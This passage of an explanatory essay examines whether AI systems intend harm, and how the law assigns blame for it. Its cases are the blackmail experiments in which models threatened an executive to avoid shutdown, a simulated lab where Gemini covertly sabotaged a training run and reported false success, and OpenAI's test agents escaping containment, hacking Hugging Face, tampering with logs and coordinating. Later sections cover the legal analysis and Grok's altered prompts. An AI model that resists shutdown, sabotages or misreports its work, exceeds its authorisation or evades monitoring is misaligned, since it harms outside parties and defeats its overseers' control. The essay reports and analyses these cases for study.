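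The most awkward objection concerns the models' own explanations. Grok 3 Beta wrote that blackmail was "risky and unethical" before going ahead, and other models wrote that "self-preservation is critical". From a person, this would be close to a confession. But models learn from vast amounts of human writing about motives, which Summerfield and colleagues note includes every sort of malign scheme. A model trained on it would write fluently about self-preservation whether or not anything like self-preservation guided its behaviour. Anthropic now blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*.

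A defender can reply that a motive can be real wherever it came from. People learn ambition and revenge partly from stories, and a man who learned revenge from films can still intend it. That seems right, but it doesn't make a model's written reasoning good evidence of intent. *AM-Bench* found that models could misbehave without showing full awareness in their reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned fully about its situation in 99.8 per cent of cases and hardly ever misbehaved. A model's behaviour when circumstances change is better evidence than what it writes about itself.

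### A formal test

In 2018 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention based on how an agent would act if circumstances were different. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues revised it in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). The basic idea is that an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without water, she wouldn't bother, so she intends their growth.

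In symbols, let *a* be what the agent did, *a′* something else it could have done, and *O* the outcome. EU stands for expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The agent intended *O* if, for some *a′*,

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have made it)

In other words, if *O* were already guaranteed, the alternative would be at least as good. Agents often have several reasons for acting, so the definition allows *O* to be part of a larger set of outcomes, but this must be the smallest set that makes the inequality true. Otherwise, side effects would count as intended. For example, Alice may give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, when no single reason would have been enough. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the smallest set of outcomes that explains her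 gift doesn't include that.

Suppose the email agent assigns a utility of 10 to staying in service and -1 to sending a threat. It also assigns a probability of 0.1 to staying in service if it does nothing and 0.6 if it threatens Johnson.

| | Threaten | Do nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | Threaten |
| Survival guaranteed | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 | Do nothing |
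| Johnson's distress guaranteed | 5 | 1 | Threaten |

The agent intended to survive, because it chooses differently when its survival is guaranteed. It foresaw Johnson's distress but didn't intend it, since guaranteeing that distress doesn't change its choice.

The formula is slightly stricter than the second row, because it fixes survival at whatever it would have been had the agent made the threat. Suppose there are ten equally likely situations. The company would keep the agent anyway in one, keep it only because of the threat in five, and wipe it regardless in four. With survival fixed in the five where the threat matters, doing nothing is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is still more than 5. Ward and colleagues would add that the agent intentionally brings about its survival only in those five, because it didn't cause its survival in the one where the company would have kept it anyway.

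The third row assumes that Johnson's distress is a by-product with no effect on his decision, which is doubtful for real blackmail. Blackmail normally works because the victim is afraid. If Johnson would be just as afraid of exposure without the email, and would cancel the wipe just as often, doing nothing would again be worth 6 and the agent wouldn't need to threaten him. The test would then count his fear as intended, because it is a means to the agent's survival. Only distress that doesn't affect his decision, such as his misery that evening, would remain a side effect. Where an offence requires only knowledge, the fact that this distress was a side effect wouldn't excuse a human blackmailer.

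Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends a particular result if it acts to influence the outcome and that result is the best one possible under its plan. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video service that picks addictive content to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which produces the most viewing time, though the service can't make this happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition wrongly implies that the service intends the viewing only when the user is asleep, while Ward and colleagues' newer definition implies that it does so only when the user is awake.

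### Running the test on real models

Nobody knows what staying in service is worth to Claude, or whether it is worth anything. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version that needs no utilities. The investigator guarantees the outcome and watches whether the behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, however its circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

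They tried this on GPT-4. When told to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user said "banana" but carried on if the user said "apple", so by this test it intended "banana" and not "apple". In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the danger obvious and triggered the refusal, but the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user to make explosives.

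The same problem affects the blackmail scene, where the model can only receive a guarantee as text. If a new email says that the company has called off the wipe, a model that wants to survive no longer has a reason to threaten Johnson. A model that is continuing a story would also drop the threat, because it no longer fits the plot. The test can identify which outcome the behaviour depends on, but it can't distinguish these two models, because both pass. A thermostat passes too, since it leaves the heating off if the room is certain to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits a system better the more that system resembles a rational agent.

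Anthropic's own variations come close to such a test. Telling a model that its replacement would pursue the same goal amounts to guaranteeing the goal. If the goal had been the only reason for the blackmail, this should have stopped it, but it didn't. That points towards survival as a reason, although some models wrote that they distrusted the replacement, so to them the goal wasn't guaranteed. In the military scene, the models leaked documents when nothing threatened their survival, so something else must have driven them there. A cleaner experiment would keep the affair and the goal conflict in the emails and cancel only the wipe.

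Newer experiments give the models more options. Lynch and colleagues built a simulated AI laboratory where the model under test objects to a training run that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In the trial the researchers describe most fully, it reasoned that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, secretly made the procedure ineffective, and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked pointed questions. Of the other eleven models, ten never sabotaged the run covertly, though many interfered and told the team.

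This is better evidence of intent than the blackmail, because Gemini could have refused or complained again, and because hiding an act requires some sensitivity to what others will notice. But Gemini remarked in 12 of the 20 trials that it might be in a test, and the researchers had developed the scene partly by looking for versions that made Gemini misbehave. Both facts weaken the evidence. The researchers treat the written reasoning cautiously, and also consider what Gemini seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, and how small changes to the scene affected it.

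For an instrumentalist, that is enough to say that some models have intended harmful things in these scenes. This claim applies only to a model under a particular set of instructions and circumstances, and it doesn't imply a wish that persists from one customer to the next. A realist would want more than transcripts. Researchers would have to find the goal inside the network, alter it, and see whether the threats stop.

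### Retrain it, withdraw it or punish it

If the intent belongs to the model, correcting one operator's prompt won't be enough, because thousands of other agents built on the same model will have the same tendency. The developer has to change the model. Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came mainly from the model's original training on text, and that later safety training failed to remove the tendency. For Claude 4, nearly all of that safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tool use.

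Training a model on similar scenes in which it behaves well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Rewriting the examples so that the model also explained its values brought the rate down to 3 per cent. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

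Anthropic prefers the less direct methods because a model can learn to pass a particular test without becoming safer elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenes like the blackmail one, and the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic also concedes that its audits can't yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own. If retraining fails, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

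Some legal scholars have asked whether the state could punish the AI itself. The Israeli criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that it could. Criminal liability requires forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind, he reasoned, and if a machine meets both requirements, it doesn't matter that it lacks other human qualities. He suggested that deleting the software would correspond to execution, taking it out of service for a fixed period to prison, and making it work for the public to community service.

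Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch seriously considered punishing AI systems in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and concluded against it. They focused on harms that would be crimes if a person had committed them, but that nobody can trace to a guilty person. They saw some benefits in punishment. Destroying a valuable system would hurt its owners and so give them a reason to be careful, and a conviction could show victims that the law condemns what happened to them.

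The usual objection to convicting a machine is that it has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch answered that the law already convicts a company by attributing its employees' states of mind to it. Borrowing from Michael Bratman, they also suggested that an AI might count as acting purposely if it steers its behaviour towards a result and adjusts when it goes off course. But they thought convicting machines would cause confusion and could encourage demands for machine rights. They thought modest changes to the criminal law for humans, along with wider civil liability, would secure most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks.

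The blackmail study adds a practical reason to agree with them. Hallevy's heaviest penalty is deletion, and the prospect of being wiped prompted the threats to Johnson. That prospect can't deter a model that doesn't respond to it, and a model that does respond might hide its offences instead of obeying the law. Retraining avoids this difficulty because it changes the model's behaviour directly. A court has to order the developer to retrain or withdraw a model, and it can do so without deciding whether the model intended anything.

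## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face: harm that no human ordered

Kyle Johnson was fictional, so blackmailing him harmed nobody. But in July 2026, during a different test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, but nobody there had told the agents to do this. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked anyone outside until Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

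OpenAI trained the models, set up the agents and ran them, so it was both developer and operator. No customer or hostile outsider contributed to the instructions. If any human intended the break-in, that person probably worked at OpenAI, but no evidence has emerged that anyone there intended it.

### The test and the break-in

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a hidden string called a *flag*. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified weakness and warned that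 other methods would fail.

For many tasks, exploiting the specified weakness couldn't produce the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

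OpenAI had also deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. According to its technical report, the agents ran without its products' system prompts, automatic review, or classifiers that block dangerous cyber work. An unreleased research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, powered the rest.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Wijk and colleagues put the number at "tens of thousands". The two accounts agree on the rest. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had improvised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the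 attack on Hugging Face.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how an automated scorer worked. Agents on the board had already found a shortcut to their flags, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

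The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. In its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

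Accounts of how long this lasted differ, mostly because they cover different periods. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's corrected figures are about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half days inside its own systems. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but some continued attacking OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July.

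Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

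### What the agents hid, and from whom

Courts accept concealment as evidence of a guilty mind because people who hide what they did usually know they shouldn't have done it. Painter testified that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7 per cent succeeded, in small trials where they made the record differ from what they had run.

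Whenever an agent's written reasoning gave a motive for tampering with its transcript, that motive was to fool the automated scorer, not a human. The agents didn't try to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. They often worked around automatic security checks at both companies, and a few put bland labels on malicious files at Hugging Face, which is the nearest they came to hiding from people. The concealment is therefore good evidence that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but weak evidence that they meant to hurt Hugging Face or feared that someone would catch them.

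The agents' comments about permission are more incriminating. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent reasoned. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. During the main phase, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board joined the attack.

A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, though it kept using credentials it had no right to. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access, because this would be *social engineering* (manipulating a person to get into a system). These exceptions help answer an objection to the blackmail experiments, in which the researchers had closed off most of the alternatives,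 because here an agent could always stop. None of them tried to alert a human, and Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered it.

All these findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had the model do most of the reading. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. These problems are more likely to have made the agents look better than worse.

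If the agents intended anything, they intended the break-in as a means. By Ward and colleagues' criterion, an agent broke in to get the scorer's details if it would have left Hugging Face alone once it had them. One agent's behavior roughly fits this criterion. It had given out hundreds of assignments on the board, and it had other agents search Hugging Face's network for a connection to the test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

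### Was it only optimisation?

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still deny that anything in the system had intentions. OpenAI's explanation gives this view some support. Much of that explanation concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its trainers didn't want. OpenAI's example is an old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle round collecting the same targets and never finished the race. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings, and training reinforced this. The sceptic would say that the agents in July did more of what had earned reward before, and that saying they wanted to fool the scorer explains no more than saying the boat wanted the targets.

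The comparison fails because the boat's behaviour earned points and the attack on Hugging Face earned none. Someone predicting the agents' behaviour from what would actually raise their scores would have expected them to submit their flags and stop. To predict what they did, one has to know what they had read and what they had wrongly concluded from it. Agents that had obtained a flag by the shortcut called themselves "poisoned", and some looked for ways to erase the evidence. One warned another agent against a trick that might show that agent its flag too early. We can make sense of this only by attributing to the agents a false belief about the scorer, and the intentional stance is much better suited to such explanations than a simple account based on reward.

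The sceptic's best answer is that training can give an agent a habit of digging endlessly, whatever it "believes". OpenAI could test this by rerunning the impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment and adding one truthful sentence saying that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents submitted their flags and stopped, that would show that the false belief had caused the digging, whereas the sceptic would have the better explanation if they kept going.

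### Seven hundred agents and one intention

The agents also helped each other at some disadvantage to themselves, which raises the possibility that they intended the attack *together*. In his 1993 essay "Shared Intention", Michael Bratman argues that two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends that they do so because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. Their plans don't fit if one insists on painting the whole house red and the other insists on blue. But they can have different reasons for painting it. One may want a new colour while the other wants to get rid of the old paint.

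The agents also had various reasons for joining the attack. Wijk and colleagues had 100 agents classified by their motives when they joined, and an agent could have several. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 showed a wish to help their peers. On Bratman's account, agents can share an intention even if their reasons differ.

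Their plans often fitted together as well. They divided the work into "lanes" and set up conventions for pausing a task or vetoing another agent's step. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. Much of this was visible on the message board. When agents started worrying about impostors, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

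Some of the coordination may not have required a shared intention, just as strangers on a crowded pavement avoid bumping into each other without one. Most of these agents ran on the same neural network, so they might well do the same thing in the same situation without any agreement. Their mailboxes seem to have arisen through both independent invention and copying. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have invented the same thing independently. About eight hours after that, a further agent looked at a mailbox on the board and copied the idea, and wrote that it was doing so. Only the copied mailbox is evidence that the agents influenced each other, since the second shows only that similar agents think alike. An investigator who saw just the finished board couldn't tell which mailboxes were copied and which were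 invented independently.

Bratman also rules out cooperation by force. If I intend that we go to New York together and get you there by locking you in the boot of my car, we aren't cooperating. Agents on the board recruited others to run experiments that would almost certainly ruin the volunteers' own tests, and pressed those that hesitated. One such agent still had a large budget for its own task, weighed this up and concluded that the sacrifice was "rational". The pressure worked by giving the agent reasons, so it is closer to persuasion than to force.

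For an instrumentalist, then, some of the smaller teams come close to sharing an intention. The whole group of 700 is a weaker candidate. Bratman had small groups in mind, and in this one some agents ignored requests to pause and many joined with only a vague hope of finding something useful.

None of this amounts to a criminal conspiracy, because the agents aren't legally people. It matters more to the engineers who test models, because testing one agent at a time can miss behaviour that arises only between agents. OpenAI had wanted the agents isolated in this setting, and it believes their unauthorised communication began with training meant to teach agents to work in teams.

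### The hacking statute, element by element

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, quoted in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

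| What a prosecutor must prove | The agents | OpenAI and its staff |
|---|---|---|
| A person did it | Software isn't a person under the Act | The Act covers both individuals and companies |
| The person accessed a computer | They entered Hugging Face's servers | They ran the agents that did |
| The access was intentional | They sought it in order to learn about the scorer | There is no sign that anyone sought it |
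| The person knew the facts that made it unauthorised | Some wrote that their task didn't permit it | They apparently learned of the access afterwards |
| The access yielded information | Code, credentials and internal data | Only through the agents |

Nobody can charge the agents, even though they come closest to meeting the mental requirements. OpenAI can face charges, but nobody there seems to have had the required state of mind. The doctrine of innocent agency applied easily to the 2025 espionage group, but it doesn't solve this problem because it also requires a human with the guilty state of mind.

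When someone shoots at one person and kills another, the law of murder carries his intention over to the actual victim, so hitting the wrong target is no defence. But OpenAI had no criminal intention to carry over to Hugging Face, because it intended its agents to attack practice programs that it was entitled to attack.

The Act does make it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. A lesser offence requires no fault as to the damage. But both require the access to be intentional, so even very careless testing doesn't satisfy the Act. Whether there was damage might also be disputed, since the Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying files may not meet that definition, though running unwanted code on 41 servers more plausibly does.

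Hugging Face could bring a civil suit under the same Act to recover the cost of dealing with the intrusion, but it would still have to prove a violation. The Act also expressly excludes suits over the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face would have to bring the most natural complaint, that OpenAI built and contained its system carelessly, under another law.

### The worm that got out of hand

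An earlier program also did more than its author wanted. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or *worm*, onto the early internet to demonstrate weaknesses in its security. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy. Administrators could fake a copy's presence to keep the worm out, so he made it copy itself one time in seven even when the check found one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres.

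Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that "intentionally" in the statute as it then stood applied only to the access, and it upheld his conviction.

*Morris* helps the defence here, although a prosecutor might hope to use it against any company that loses control of its agents. The conviction rested on Morris's intent to enter other people's computers without permission, and that element is missing here. He wrote his worm to enter them and was mistaken about what it would do once inside, whereas OpenAI had tried, badly, to keep its agents contained. The case would be a close match if OpenAI had sent its agents into Hugging Face's servers without permission, meaning only to have a harmless look round, and the agents had then crashed the servers.

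### "OpenAI employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee on 30 September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute.

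Bailey has the stronger argument about a charge over the July break-in. Ohm's substitution is a good test of the conduct, and it shows that people go to prison for such things. But it also adds a human who knew what was happening, and the prosecution's difficulty is that no such person existed.

The substitution doesn't settle whether OpenAI is guilty, even if we accept it. If an employee taking a hacking exam is told to attack only a practice program but breaks into Hugging Face to find out how the examiners mark, the employee has committed a crime. Whether the employer has too depends on when the law treats an employee's intent as the company's, a question that also arises in the case of Grok's changed instructions.

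Ohm seems to know the limits of his argument, since he told the senators that autonomous systems raise hard questions for criminal statutes that depend on human intent. He urged them to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He and Bailey largely agree about what the law is now but disagree about changing it. Bailey isn't sure that rewriting the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

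### What OpenAI knew before it restarted the test

Recklessness still matters outside the CFAA, both for other legal claims and for how much blame OpenAI deserves. A reckless person knows of an unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, so whether OpenAI was reckless depends largely on what people at the company had noticed. OpenAI's technical report gives some of the relevant dates.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | How they responded |
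|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The company did not grasp the wider implications |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using an internal service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found signs that an intruder had administrator control of the same service | They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes |
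| 7 July | They believed that the fixes were in place | They resumed the cyber tests |

The agents that later attacked Hugging Face were taking the same test and set up a new message board within about a day of the restart.

This is strong evidence of negligence. Recklessness is harder to establish, because the people who approved the restart had just repaired the weakness they knew about, and most of the trouble they had seen was inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The on-call staff of 27 June did know about it, so arguing that "OpenAI" consciously ran the risk would require combining the two groups' knowledge. Agents had also used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated training. If anyone who approved the restart knew that, the case for recklessness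 would be much stronger.

OpenAI ran the test to find out which safeguards its models needed, and that respectable purpose bears on whether the risk was *unjustifiable*. The purpose justifies turning off safeguards that would distort the measurement, such as a classifier that blocks attacks. But it doesn't obviously justify a lack of monitoring, because a monitor can watch an agent and raise an alarm without making the agent any worse at the test.

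### The second time

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that the first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they were capable of it, but that nobody can say so after the second, third or fourth incident.

Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems in tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's models reached three organisations, according to a headline carried by Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. LawAI (2026), a research institute on AI law, writes that the UK's AI Security Institute has also reported serious containment failures.

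A company's blame depends on what it knew when it started its own test. If Anthropic's or Meta's tests took place before July, each could still say that it was surprised, since it couldn't have known in June about a disclosure made in August. From September on, neither company can say this, nor can any other laboratory that follows the news. A laboratory that runs a similar test today without better containment is disregarding a risk it knows about, so a break-in that might have been negligent in July would probably be reckless now.

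Kajunju goes further and thinks another incident would be "at a minimum knowing". That is too strong, because a few incidents don't make another one practically certain. But if the company ran enough agents, it could be nearly certain that one of them would break in, even while thinking any particular agent very unlikely to. If one run in a thousand led to a break-in, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one break-in among 10,000 runs would be about 99.995 per cent.

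Courts are wary of this kind of reasoning, with some reason. A firm that builds enough bridges can be practically certain that a worker will eventually get hurt, but if it takes proper care, we don't say it knowingly injures people. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents break out, and these agents were far from independent of one another. Even proof of knowledge might not be enough under the CFAA, because in 1986 Congress changed the state of mind required for access offences like this one from "knowingly" to "intentionally", to protect people who access the wrong computer by mistake.

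OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained in November that California was singling the company out for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This is a fair point about whether OpenAI fell below industry standards, but it is also an awkward admission that the risk is now common knowledge.

### Enforcement so far

State officials acted first. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states also told the company to preserve its records, including, Fox Business reports, those of earlier intrusions and of any case in which a model left notes for future versions of itself. These requests are sensible because they would help establish what the company knew before July. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own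 inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless", according to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley was speaking as a politician, but whether those decisions were reckless is also the right legal question.

The first lawsuit to test the hacking laws came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It relies on California's computer crime statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or *causes* someone or something to access it. Because it covers causing access, the statute is a better fit than the CFAA for a company whose agents gained the access. LASST also invokes AB 316, a new California law that stops defendants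 from blaming an AI's autonomy.

But the statute still contains the word "knowingly", and taking away an excuse doesn't prove that OpenAI knew. LASST therefore depends on its allegation, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. The events of 27 June and 5 July are its best evidence for this. LASST may also have to show that it is entitled to sue, since the statute gives that right to the owner of the computer or data. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

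The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, also has an inquiry under way. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, views AI agents as tools. On that view, a company can't escape responsibility by calling its agent "rogue". Treating agents as tools suits claims about carelessness, but it makes a charge of intentional hacking harder for prosecutors to prove. If the agent is only a tool, its written remarks about lacking permission don't show that anyone knew permission was lacking. And if it does something its owner didn't want, it has malfunctioned, like a car whose brakes fail. The FTC can avoid this difficulty because it can find a practice unfair without proving that anyone intended the harm. Some of the people Johnson interviewed suggested that it treat hacks by agents as unfair practices.

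Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). That ability wouldn't have been enough in July, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but didn't know it needed to. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley has proposed making companies liable for their agents' attacks. "If you break it, you pay for it", he said at the hearing. Victims would then be compensated without an inquiry into anyone's intent. Other senators worried that strict American rules would help China catch up.

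The most recent and most substantial step came on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public. He calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

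Bonta has changed the description of the act, much as Elizabeth Anscombe would have suggested. OpenAI's act was intentional when described as "running a test with the safeguards turned off", as the company acknowledged in its own reports, but not when described as "breaking into Hugging Face". Whether its people knew that the other precautions were inadequate is still in dispute. The 80 incidents will help Bonta only to the extent that OpenAI knew about them before it restarted the test on 7 July.

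## Grok's changed instructions: when the platform writes the system prompt

Someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote the instruction that made the chatbot Grok bring up "white genocide" in May 2025, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face. When Grok praised Hitler that July, xAI blamed other instructions of its own. Grok has an account on the social network X and replies in public when a user tags it. X and xAI belonged to the same corporate group, which had trained the model, written the system prompt, operated the agent and owned the site where the posts appeared, so there was no outside operator or platform to blame. But it isn't obvious when what one person at a company wants or knows counts as what the company wants or knows.

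### The edits

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an earlier incident. In February 2025, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had added it "because they thought it would help" and that Musk wasn't involved. xAI removed the instruction.

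On 14 May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence. When a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. This was roughly right, though a chatbot's explanation of itself is usually poor evidence. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said its review process for such changes "was circumvented". It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white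 genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI didn't say what had happened to whoever was responsible.

Two sets of instructions may have contributed to the July episode. Around the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were substantiated. On 8 July, Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", approved of putting people in camps, and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from the prompt the same day.

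When xAI apologised three days later, it blamed different instructions. It said a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored instructions the company no longer used. Its engineers ran experiments to find the lines responsible, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three they identified. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in a thread. They were live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. xAI then deleted the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

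This explanation is plausible, since a model told to match an extremist's tone is likely to write extremist things. But outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments, and the explanation is convenient for xAI because it makes the change an accident and leaves out the "politically incorrect" line. That line was deliberate. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. According to The Decoder's summary of tests by the New York Times, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, though they still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. So people at xAI were trying to change Grok's politics and only partly controlled the result, but this doesn't show that any of them wanted it to praise Hitler.

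### What it is for a company to intend something

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, a group needs goals, a view of its surroundings, and the ability to act on both to be an agent. A company can qualify, unlike a crowd waiting for a bus, because its procedures let it adopt a policy, keep to it and correct it when something goes wrong.

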